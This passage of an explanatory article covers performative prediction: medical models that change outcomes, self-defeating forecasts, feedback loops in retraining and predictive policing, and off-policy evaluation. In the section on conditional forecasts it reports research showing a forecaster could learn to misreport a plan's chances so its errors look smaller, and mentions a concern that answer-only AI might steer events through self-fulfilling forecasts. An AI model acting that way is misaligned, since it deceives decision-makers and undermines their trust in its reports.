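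The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row, while many preventive programmes resemble the last. Suppose a model classes 100 patients as high-risk, of whom 30 would have a heart attack, and 100 as low-risk, of whom 10 would. A new drug for the high-risk group halves its heart attacks to 15. Total heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, and the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If the drug left only 5 heart attacks in the high-risk group, the AUC would be 0.41, which is worse than guessing. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its poor AUC, heart attacks would rise again.

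van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This differs from the everyday meaning. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did, so its ranking came true more strongly but that number did not.

They also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect, keeping only treatments that help on average. Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulation can't show how common such models are in hospitals.

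### Calibration before and after

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have caught the change, because the model predicted that 110 patients would survive and 90 did. More generally, a second theorem shows that if a model was well calibrated on the old records and is still well calibrated once doctors use it, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the treatment does not affect the outcome being predicted.

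If a model is calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals the share of that group who had the outcome under the old policy. If it is still calibrated after deployment, the same prediction equals the share under the new policy, so the two shares are equal. If the group's treatment changed, one share is its average outcome with treatment and the other is its average outcome without it. Since the shares are equal, the treatment had no average effect on that group.

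Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude from this that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions, but that is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. In their own example, if the hospital had used predicted deaths to give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival in both groups would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but a hundred patients would have avoided the side effects.

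With more than two kinds of patient, opposite changes in survival can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives two equally large groups the same prediction, and the new policy raises survival by 10 percentage points in one and lowers it by 10 in the other. The model stays calibrated, even though the policy has helped one group and harmed the other.

### Falling accuracy as a sign of success

Hospitals and regulators usually monitor a deployed model by checking whether its predictions are still accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found this emphasis in guidance from both the American and European medicines regulators. But accuracy can fall because the model has stopped working, for example because the patients changed, or because it worked so well that doctors prevented what it predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore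 have the lowest measured accuracy, and that doctors may then stop trusting them.

A model's success in preventing the outcomes it predicts isn't always a plausible explanation for its poor results. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it may help explain the first Epic sepsis model's poor results at the University of Michigan, but a simpler explanation is that the model mostly picked up what doctors already suspected.

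The direction of a calibration error is more informative than its size. In the radiotherapy example, fewer patients survived than the model predicted, which suggests harm if nothing else has changed. In the heart attack example, fewer patients had heart attacks than predicted, which suggests benefit under the same assumption. In practice, staffing, other treatments and the season also change, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the model's. A randomized trial that gives the model to some care teams and not to others can separate them.

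Hospitals can at least record what happens between the prediction and the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If the predicted event becomes rare, it is reasonable to think the model helped prevent it when doctors nearly always follow its recommendations, but not when they ignore them.

The table of rising and falling AUCs is hard to use in practice because doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. Suppose they had treated half of each tumour group before the model arrived, and survival was 30% for fast-growing tumours and 70% for slow-growing ones. If the new policy lowered the first figure to 20% and left the second unchanged, the AUC would rise while average survival fell from 50% to 45%. Now suppose radiotherapy does help with slow-growing tumours, and only 30% of those patients survive without it. The new policy would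 then raise their survival from 50% to 70%, and average survival from 40% to 45%. The AUC would rise again, so it no longer distinguishes harm from benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work, along with inputs that have more than two values and harm to groups that the model's inputs don't identify.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors' own predictions can be self-fulfilling too. Many people who are resuscitated after their heart stops remain in a coma, and most of the deaths among them follow a decision to limit or withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely. Nobody then learns whether they would have recovered if treatment had continued.

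In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients in one centre's records, of whom 1,431 had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), but all the experts on a case did so in only 227. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in only 203 cases.

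These figures suggest that a minority of the patients had a real chance of recovery, but they are only the experts' opinions. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Their sense of who recovers also presumably comes partly from patients whose doctors stopped treatment.

A more direct test is to follow patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and kept life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong; for example, of the 29 patients with a good outcome who were tested in the first week, 5 had neither normal pupil responses nor normal corneal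 responses. No patient with two or more warning signs within two weeks had a good outcome.

The usual tests therefore do have predictive value, and doctors have better grounds for relying on a combination of them than on one alone. But even if all 33 patients who did well had the necessary tests, finding no errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. The study also left out 39 patients whose life support ended early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, which makes it less likely that many would have recovered.

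*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Withdrawing life support from a patient who is predicted to die changes the outcome if the patient would otherwise have survived, but only the manner of death if the patient would have died anyway. The record is the same either way, so neither doctors nor a model trained on it can learn from it whether the prophecy changed the outcome.

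### Whether a correct public forecast exists

If announcing a forecast changes what happens, there may be no number that would still be correct once announced. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible.

Let g(p) be the probability of an event after someone publicly announces the probability p. The forecast is correct if g(p) = p. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used a theorem from topology to prove that correct forecasts exist as long as people's response has no sudden jumps. For a single probability, g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1, because a probability can't be below 0 or above 1. The graph of g therefore starts on or above the line y = p and ends on or below it, so if it has no jumps it must meet the line somewhere. For example, if people become steadily more careful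 as forecasts of an epidemic get worse, so that g(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, then announcing 56% makes the probability 56%.

The argument fails if the response has a jump. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified example based on Covid-19. Officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to distancing, which keeps infections low, so the true probability becomes 0. A forecast of 50% or lower leads to no distancing and many infections, so the true probability becomes 1. Every possible forecast therefore makes itself wrong. Real policies often have such jumps because they depend on thresholds.

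### Accurate on average, wrong every time

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) appears to contradict this. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions, no matter how the predictions affect outcomes. The proof does not assume that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions.

The two results are consistent because they use different definitions of accuracy. Perdomo's forecaster may choose between forecasts at random, and has to pass only a chosen collection of tests. Each test c gives a weight to every combination of a case's inputs x and forecast p, and the forecaster passes if the weighted average error is close to zero:

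|E[c(x, p) · (y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where y is the outcome and ε is a small tolerance. With a constant weight of 1, the test requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome. Other weights check the forecasts for particular groups or at particular levels of risk.

In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can toss a coin to choose between announcing 50% and 50.1%. If the forecast is 50%, officials do nothing and many people fall ill. If it is 50.1%, officials order distancing and few people fall ill. Over many epidemics, the forecasts average about 50% and about half the epidemics are large. Any test whose weights vary smoothly with the forecast will treat 50% and 50.1% as almost the same, so the forecaster passes. But each announcement makes the outcome certain, so the announced probability is always off by about 50 points.

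Perdomo's general method for finding such forecasts starts with existing methods that keep errors balanced even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs one of these methods on a series of real cases, keeps every version of the prediction rule it produces, and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases make it about ten times smaller.

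A forecast can pass all these tests without being useful. In Perdomo's example, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Choosing at random between 50% and a number just above it passes every smooth test. But these forecasts hardly vary, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is 0.25. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and always forecasting 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either strategy would have an average squared error of only 0.01.

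The forecasts that pass the tests have the largest squared error of all those available, and the two with the smallest lead to opposite results. If the event is a bank failure, it matters which of the two the forecaster announces, but their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

The same difficulty arises when several different forecasts would each be exactly right if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will see the answer. An answer of either 10% or 90% would make itself true, so whoever picks the number helps to decide the company's future. Heitzig's concern is that AI systems built only to answer questions could learn to use this freedom to steer events. He proposes reporting a range of probabilities, calculated by a fixed rule, that stays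 right whichever part of it people act on. This removes the choice, but a wide range may not help an investor much.

### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecaster could avoid these puzzles by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Heitzig objects that this assumption becomes false as soon as someone reads the forecast, which then describes a situation other than the real one. In the Covid-19 example, the forecast would be "many infections", which would be wrong once officials responded. It would still be a useful warning to a reader who knows that it assumes no response.

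Boeken and colleagues recommend stating that assumption and adding a forecast for the alternative. A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action people might take, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. If officials choose distancing and few people fall ill, the forecast is correct. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

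This works because the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision. Once the decision is fixed, it no longer matters what anyone announced:

P(outcome | action, forecast) = P(outcome | action).

If this condition holds, there is exactly one correct conditional forecast. The condition can fail if the forecast also affects the outcome by another route. For example, the forecast might frighten people into staying at home without waiting for an order, and the forecaster would then have to include their behaviour among the conditions. The condition can also fail if a hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which quantities can affect which, not how strongly, a correct forecast is guaranteed only when the action separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

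In medicine, a conditional forecast gives a patient's expected outcomes with and without a treatment, which are the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) for similar patients. For the radiotherapy patients, it would give 40% survival with treatment and 20% without for fast-growing tumours, and 70% either way for slow-growing ones. A doctor could see who benefits, and the figures would stay right whatever the doctor decided. Medical researchers call this prediction under intervention. Balcarcel and colleagues note that it needs data from a randomised trial, or observational records with no hidden confounding. A hospital that had given radiotherapy to everyone would have no records for estimating the 20% survival without it.

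Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because people take only one of the actions. Boeken and colleagues show how this can reward a dishonest forecaster. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance, and a manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. A forecaster rewarded for low squared error has an expected error of 0.25 if it reports both figures honestly. If it instead claims that the better plan has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the manager never tries the better plan. Training a model once on fixed records creates no such incentive, since its forecasts can't change those records, but a model trained on scores it earns in use could learn to misreport in this way.

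The manager could instead pay the forecaster for the success of the chosen plan. The forecaster then gains by steering the manager to the better plan, but has no reason to give accurate probabilities, since forecasts of 90% and 10% lead to the same choice as 50% and 25%. Adding a bonus for accuracy on the chosen plan solves this, as long as the bonus is too small for the forecaster to gain by steering the manager to the worse plan. The manager can check the forecast for the other plan only by trying that plan at least occasionally.

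## Models retrained on data they have shaped

Organisations that use predictive models usually retrain them on recent records. If a model's predictions change what people do, those records reflect the last version's effects, and the next version will affect later records in turn. With repeated retraining, successive versions may settle on a model that correctly predicts the outcomes it helps to produce, but they may also swing back and forth or move further from such a model with every round.

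### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this process mathematically. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here, deploying the model θ produces a distribution D(θ), which can be different for every model. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

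PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single deployment is enough to check whether a model is stable. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

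Suppose a shop buys stock and advertising according to its sales forecast, so that a higher forecast leads to higher sales. Average daily sales are 10 + e × forecast, where e measures the strength of the effect. If the shop retrains its model by minimising squared error, each new forecast equals average daily sales under the previous forecast.

| Round | Forecast if e = 0.5 | Forecast if e = 1.2 |
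|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Long run | 20 | Grows without limit |

Suppose average sales are 10 + e × the forecast. With e = 0.5, a forecast of 20 leads to average sales of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so it is stable. With e = 1.2, the only forecast that equals the average sales it leads to is −50, and retraining moves forecasts away from it.

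### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three quantities have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The researchers measure the move by the "earth mover's distance", the average distance over which someone would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the shop, ε is e.
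- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which is its minimum curvature. With a high γ, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best model.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, the most that its slope can change when either the model or the data change by one unit.

If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the loss changes by at most εβ. The best model is where the slope is zero. Because the slope rises by at least γ for each unit the model moves, a move of at most εβ/γ brings it back to zero. If εβ/γ is less than 1, as the condition requires, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before, and the distance to the stable model is multiplied by at most εβ/γ each time.

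For squared error, the slope is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2 and the condition becomes e < 1. With e = 0.5, the forecast's distance from 20 halves every round, going from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5.

The theorem's guarantee can also fail if any of its assumptions is not met. Perdomo and colleagues give a case where the loss has no curvature and the best model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. Thresholds like the one in the Covid-19 example also violate the assumptions, because no finite ε allows for a sudden jump in the outcome.

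The researchers tested the theorem on real credit records by simulating how applicants would respond to the model. In the simulation, applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, but these changes did not affect whether they would repay. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the details were hard to change, but diverged when they were easy enough to change.

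### An optimal model that exaggerates

In the shop example, the stable forecast is also the optimal one, but the two can differ if predictions affect how predictable the outcomes are. Perdomo and colleagues demonstrate this with a biased coin, and the same equations can describe loans.

Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it forecast a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group would repay. The bank offers better terms to people with higher forecasts, so each 4-point increase in a group's forecast raises its repayment rate by 1 point.

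| Model | Forecasts (stronger, weaker) | Repayment rates (stronger, weaker) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the forecasts had any effect | 70%, 30% | 75%, 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7%, 23.3% | 76.7%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal model is badly calibrated, but it has the lowest error because its exaggerated forecasts make the two groups easier to tell apart, partly by driving more of the weaker group into default. It is optimal only in terms of the loss, and a bank that wanted to help weaker borrowers would prefer any of the other models. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that the loss can also reward good outcomes, in which case the optimal model helps bring them about.

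The choice between stable and optimal models matters less when the data respond weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. When the response is strong, this limit may be too loose to be useful. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, warn that a stable model can be far from optimal and may even have the highest performative risk of any model.

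### Patrols and crime records in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses crime records to suggest where police should patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known products, adapted its method from models of earthquakes. In its model, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted chance of more crime in the same area, just as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

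Some of the crime records used to direct patrols come from residents who call the police, and others from officers who see a crime while on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they go, so their current patrols affect the records that will direct later ones.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this could do in Oakland, California. They chose drug use as their measure of crime because a national health survey covers it independently of the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But police records from 2010 had about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

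The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. Its choice of neighbourhoods for extra patrols would have exposed Black people to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. This first result involves no feedback, because the extra patrols added no records, and is another case of a label that measures the wrong thing.

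To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Compared with the first simulation, the gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other areas grew over the year. Because the 20% increase was assumed, the experiment shows how a feedback loop could develop but not how strong it would be in practice.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime and uses crime reports instead of arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that the Oakland data did include reports that led to no arrest. Another objection was that people don't always use drugs at home, where the estimate placed them. Lum considers home a reasonable approximation because about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and most drug use happens indoors. The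 feedback result doesn't depend on this estimate, because extra recording in targeted areas would have made the records unrepresentative even if they had been representative at first.

### Why the loop runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gets another ball of the same colour.

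If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on luck and the starting records. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A department that ends up sending 80% of its patrols to A will find 80% of its crimes there, so the predictions will look accurate. Dividing crimes by patrols would show that the rates are equal, but the model uses only the crime counts.

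If the rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more crime. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, patrols allocated in proportion to crime would go to B 52% of the time, but the urn eventually sends them there every time. That policy is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because all the new records then come from B.

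"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. If patrols start evenly split and we ignore chance variation, retraining every month on that month's discoveries alone raises the odds in favour of B by a tenth each month, and B gets 90% of the patrols after two years. If the police instead keep every record, as in the basic urn, B's records must grow about 31-billion-fold before B gets that share. So a feedback loop between neighbourhoods with similar crime rates is a practical concern mainly for software that gives more weight to recent crimes, as PredPol does.

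Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and residents of both neighbourhoods report crime at its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. But real reporting rates vary by type of crime and by area, for instance because some communities trust the police less, so the reports would add their own bias.

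### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before they reach the model, with a larger share discarded from neighbourhoods that police visit more often. If 900 patrols go to A and 100 go to B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime, police will discover about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B.

| | Patrols | Crimes discovered | Share of records discarded | Records kept |
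|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The remaining records correctly imply equal crime rates. The department doesn't need to change the software, which is useful if a private company owns it. However, the model now learns from only 18 crimes instead of 100. The department would waste less data if it kept all 100 and gave each a weight that falls as the number of patrols rises. Neither method works for a neighbourhood that patrols never visit.

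The researchers tested the correction with Lum and Isaac's data. They compared the two Oakland areas with the most drug incidents, treating the survey estimates as the true crime rates. By those rates, the area with the most incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The urn model eventually sent every patrol there when it used only discovered crimes, but it stayed close to 56.7% with the correction.

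They repeated the test with PredPol's algorithm, which they retrained every day for a year on the previous 180 days of records. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right level, even when the records included many reports from residents. With the correction, the split still fluctuated, but around the right level.

These tests covered only two areas at a time, and the correction assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, fewer crimes would occur in the neighbourhood with more patrols, which would counteract the feedback loop.

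### Evidence from real police departments

Nobody used PredPol to direct patrols in the Oakland studies. The Markup, a news organisation, found that few independent reviews of predictive policing software had used real data, because the companies had not released any. Its article *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examines predictions that PredPol made for police departments. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population. In Elgin, Illinois, the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions were richer than average. The company rejects accusations of bias and points out that its algorithm doesn't use data on race.

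These figures show where the software sent police, but not that a feedback loop was the reason. Residents of those neighbourhoods may have reported more crime, or more crime may have happened there. To separate these explanations, researchers would need logs of where officers actually went and a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police.

### Hospital models that learn from their own success

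In hospitals, the danger is often that acting on a prediction makes it look wrong in later data, rather than confirming it as in a runaway loop. If a model identifies high-risk patients and doctors save them, the next version is trained on data in which such patients appear to be at low risk.

Suppose that 1,000 similar patients arrive at the hospital each year, that 40% would die with ordinary care, and that extra care can reduce this to 20%. The first model, trained on older records, correctly predicts a 40% risk. The table compares keeping this model with retraining it every year on the previous year's patients.

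| How the hospital uses the model | Predicted risk | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrains; gives extra care above a predicted risk of 30% | Always 40% | 200 |
| Retrains; gives extra care above a predicted risk of 30% | Alternates between 40% and 20% | Alternates between 200 and 400 |
| Retrains; increases care in proportion to predicted risk | Settles at 26.7% | 267 |

In the second row, successful treatment makes patients look safe, so they lose the extra care and many die, which makes the group look high-risk again. The third row assumes that every 10 points of predicted risk lead to enough extra care to lower the death rate by 5 points. The predictions then follow the shop's equation with e = −0.5 and converge. The final model is perfectly calibrated, but 67 more patients die each year than with the original model, whose predictions were twice the recorded death rate. Real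 hospitals would usually mix old and new records, which would make the swings smaller.

A 2023 simulation study by Akhil Vaid and colleagues examined this problem using 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes the study's three scenarios.

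When a hospital retrains a model that doctors have already used, the retraining can help at first by adapting the model to new conditions. It can then make the model worse, because treatment has changed the relationship between patients' symptoms and their outcomes.

The second scenario involves a new model for a different outcome. When clinicians use a sepsis model to prevent sepsis, they also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed. A model later trained to predict death will therefore underestimate the risk for patients prone to sepsis, even though nobody has retrained the sepsis model.

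In the third scenario, two models run at the same time. If doctors act on one prediction, the other becomes out of date, because it is based on data collected before the treatment. The hospital would have to collect new data before using the second prediction, which may be expensive or impractical.

These results come from simulated use of the models, so they depend on the researchers' assumptions about how doctors would respond and how well treatment would work. The researchers recommend that health systems record every patient whose care a prediction influenced. Model developers could then at least analyze those patients separately, as they would any others whose treatment affected the outcome.

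Fybish and Susnjak discuss a more direct solution, a hold-out set of patients whose care the model is not allowed to influence. These patients' outcomes provide clean data for retraining, but the method is ethically difficult if the model works. In the example above, withholding the extra care from 50 of the 1,000 patients would cause about ten more deaths a year. Those 50 patients would also give only a rough estimate of the untreated risk, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

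### What later research has proved

Researchers have extended the convergence theorem since 2020. According to the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, retraining can also converge when people adapt gradually, for example because they need time to learn how a bank scores them. The original theorem rarely applies to neural networks, whose loss is not a convex function of their parameters. A later version assumes that people respond to a model's predictions, not its parameters, and requires the loss to be convex only in those predictions, a condition that is much easier to satisfy. Retraining can become chaotic when several organisations deploy models that affect the same population.

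Other researchers try to find the optimal model directly. They usually deploy several models, estimate how the data respond, and calculate which model would do best. Kim and Perdomo noted in 2022 that all the existing methods needed strong assumptions about that response. Their method covers cases where a prediction can change a person's outcome but not the model's inputs. For example, a dropout warning can change whether a student graduates but not last year's grades. The method estimates the chance of each outcome for every combination of inputs and prediction, and picks the prediction with the best expected result for each person. Records from a single model are usually not enough to make these estimates, because the model will have given similar people the same prediction.

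In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) added a way to calculate confidence intervals for models trained in this setting. The intervals cover the uncertainty that comes from having limited data.

### The missing measurements

Researchers have proved more about retraining than they have measured. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study in which researchers deployed a series of models and recorded the distribution each one produced. In most experiments, researchers add an invented response to the model to a real dataset, as Perdomo and colleagues did with the credit records. Fybish and Susnjak found that many of the proposed remedies have been tested only on theoretical models or synthetic data. Studies such as the one on Wisconsin's dropout warnings measure a real response, but only to one system and only near its cut-offs.

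So an organisation will seldom know whether it meets the convergence theorem's condition, even though the condition is exact. Jessica Hullman raised a related objection in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), a post on a statistics blog. She wrote that the 2020 paper doesn't address when it is worth estimating people's response to a model, which developers want to know.

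Estimating how people respond to a model can take a long time. Drivers react to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers may take years to change their finances and apply again. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for an organisation that has to wait years after every deployment.

The estimate can also be badly wrong if anything else changes in the meantime. In the shop, a forecast of 0 leads to sales of 10 and a forecast of 10 leads to sales of 15. An owner who knew the relationship was linear could calculate e = 0.5 from these two results and go directly to the stable forecast of 20. But if good weather had added 2 to sales in the second period, the owner would calculate e = 0.7 and a stable forecast of 33. A chain of shops could avoid this mistake by using different forecasts in randomly chosen branches at the same time.

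Some problems have a simpler solution than modelling how people respond to a prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a navigation app could offer drivers several routes and let them choose at random, so that they don't all take the one predicted to be fastest. They advise against building voters' reactions into election forecasts, even if this made the forecasts more accurate, because such forecasts should be simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters.

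## Judging a new policy from old records

Testing a new policy on real people can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so organisations often use existing records to estimate how well it would work. This is called off-policy evaluation. It is harder than testing a predictor because the records contain outcomes only for the actions taken. If a customer saw an advert for shoes and ignored it, the records don't show whether they would have clicked on one for hats.

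### Loans that nobody made

A bank must approve a loan to find out whether the applicant repays it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a label. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with bail, where earlier decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict.

Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on paper. Loan officers interview them and approve the 200 who seem most reliable, of whom 20 default. Of the other 800, 320 would have defaulted. A model trained on past approved loans predicts a 10% risk for all 1,000, and the default rate among held-out approved loans matches that prediction. If the bank then drops the interviews and approves everyone with a predicted risk below 15%, it will expect 100 defaults, but 340 applicants will default.

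*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that some decision-makers are stricter than others. Say a bank assigns applicants to two officers at random. The strict officer approves 20 in every 100, and 2 of them default. The lenient officer approves the same kinds of people plus 40 more, and 12 of those 60 default. The extra 40 account for 10 defaults, which gives a default rate of 25% among people the strict officer would have refused. The records still have no outcomes for people whom both officers would refuse.

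### Weighting the clicks

Websites have an advantage over banks here because their software makes the choices and can record the probability of each one. Suppose a news site randomly picks one item to show per page view, A with 90% probability and B with 10%.

| | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Item B | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

A simple offline test counts how often a policy picks the item that the user clicked. "Always show A" matches 450 of the 530 clicks, or 85%, and "always show B" matches the other 15%. But A has more clicks only because the site showed it nine times as often.

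To correct for this, let μ(a|x) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in case x, and π(a|x) the same probability under the new policy. If r̄(x, a) is the average reward (here, the click rate) for that action in that case, the value of the new policy is

V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a|x) · r̄(x, a)].

The records come from the old policy, so we multiply and divide each term by μ(a|x):

V(π) = E[Σₐ μ(a|x) · (π(a|x)/μ(a|x)) · r̄(x, a)].

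This is the average reward under the old policy, with each reward multiplied by the weight w = π(a|x)/μ(a|x). The n records provide an estimate of it:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ.

This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, uses the same idea as the weights used to recover the untreated risk of patients. For "always show B", each view of B gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each view of A gets 0. The 80 clicks on B count as 800, which is 8% of 10,000 views. For "always show A", the 450 clicks on A count as 450/0.9 = 500, or 5%.

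Here the plain click rates would have given the same answers, because the site chose what to show without considering who the user was. If it had shown B mostly to readers who click often, B's plain click rate would have been too high, and the weights would have corrected it.

The estimate for B has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.27 if the site had shown B on all 10,000 views. B's 3-point lead over A is still convincing, but if the site had shown B only 1% of the time, the standard error would have been 2.8 points.

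If the site never showed B, overlap fails, as it did for the asthmatics with pneumonia. The weight is 1/0, so the estimate is undefined. A program that doesn't check for this might still report 0%, because the weighted clicks on B add up to zero.

### Long lists and capped weights

Recommender systems usually show lists, and there are about nine billion ways to fill five places from 100 products. Each list is therefore very rare in the records, so some weights become very large. If the old policy had a 0.1% chance of showing a list and the new one has a 50% chance, one click on that list counts as 500 clicks.

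Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the estimate less noisy but biased. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) examined a test at the advertising company Criteo in which the cap had to be below about 100 to keep the noise acceptable, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small bias. Capping also distorts the estimate most where the new policy differs most from the old one, which is where its designers hope it is better.

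Dividing by the total of the capped weights instead of by n partly makes up for what the cap removes. But this correction assumes that the capped cases are like the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example with a few registered customers who buy a lot and many unknown visitors who buy little. The new policy raises the average reward from 1.9 to 2.1 by serving registered customers better. The cap mostly affects those customers, so the estimate is 1.8 and the better policy looks worse. They solve this by making the correction separately for each kind of case.

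### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to train a model r̂(x, a) to predict the reward of each action, and use it to fill in the missing outcomes. If the model is wrong, so is the answer. Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))],

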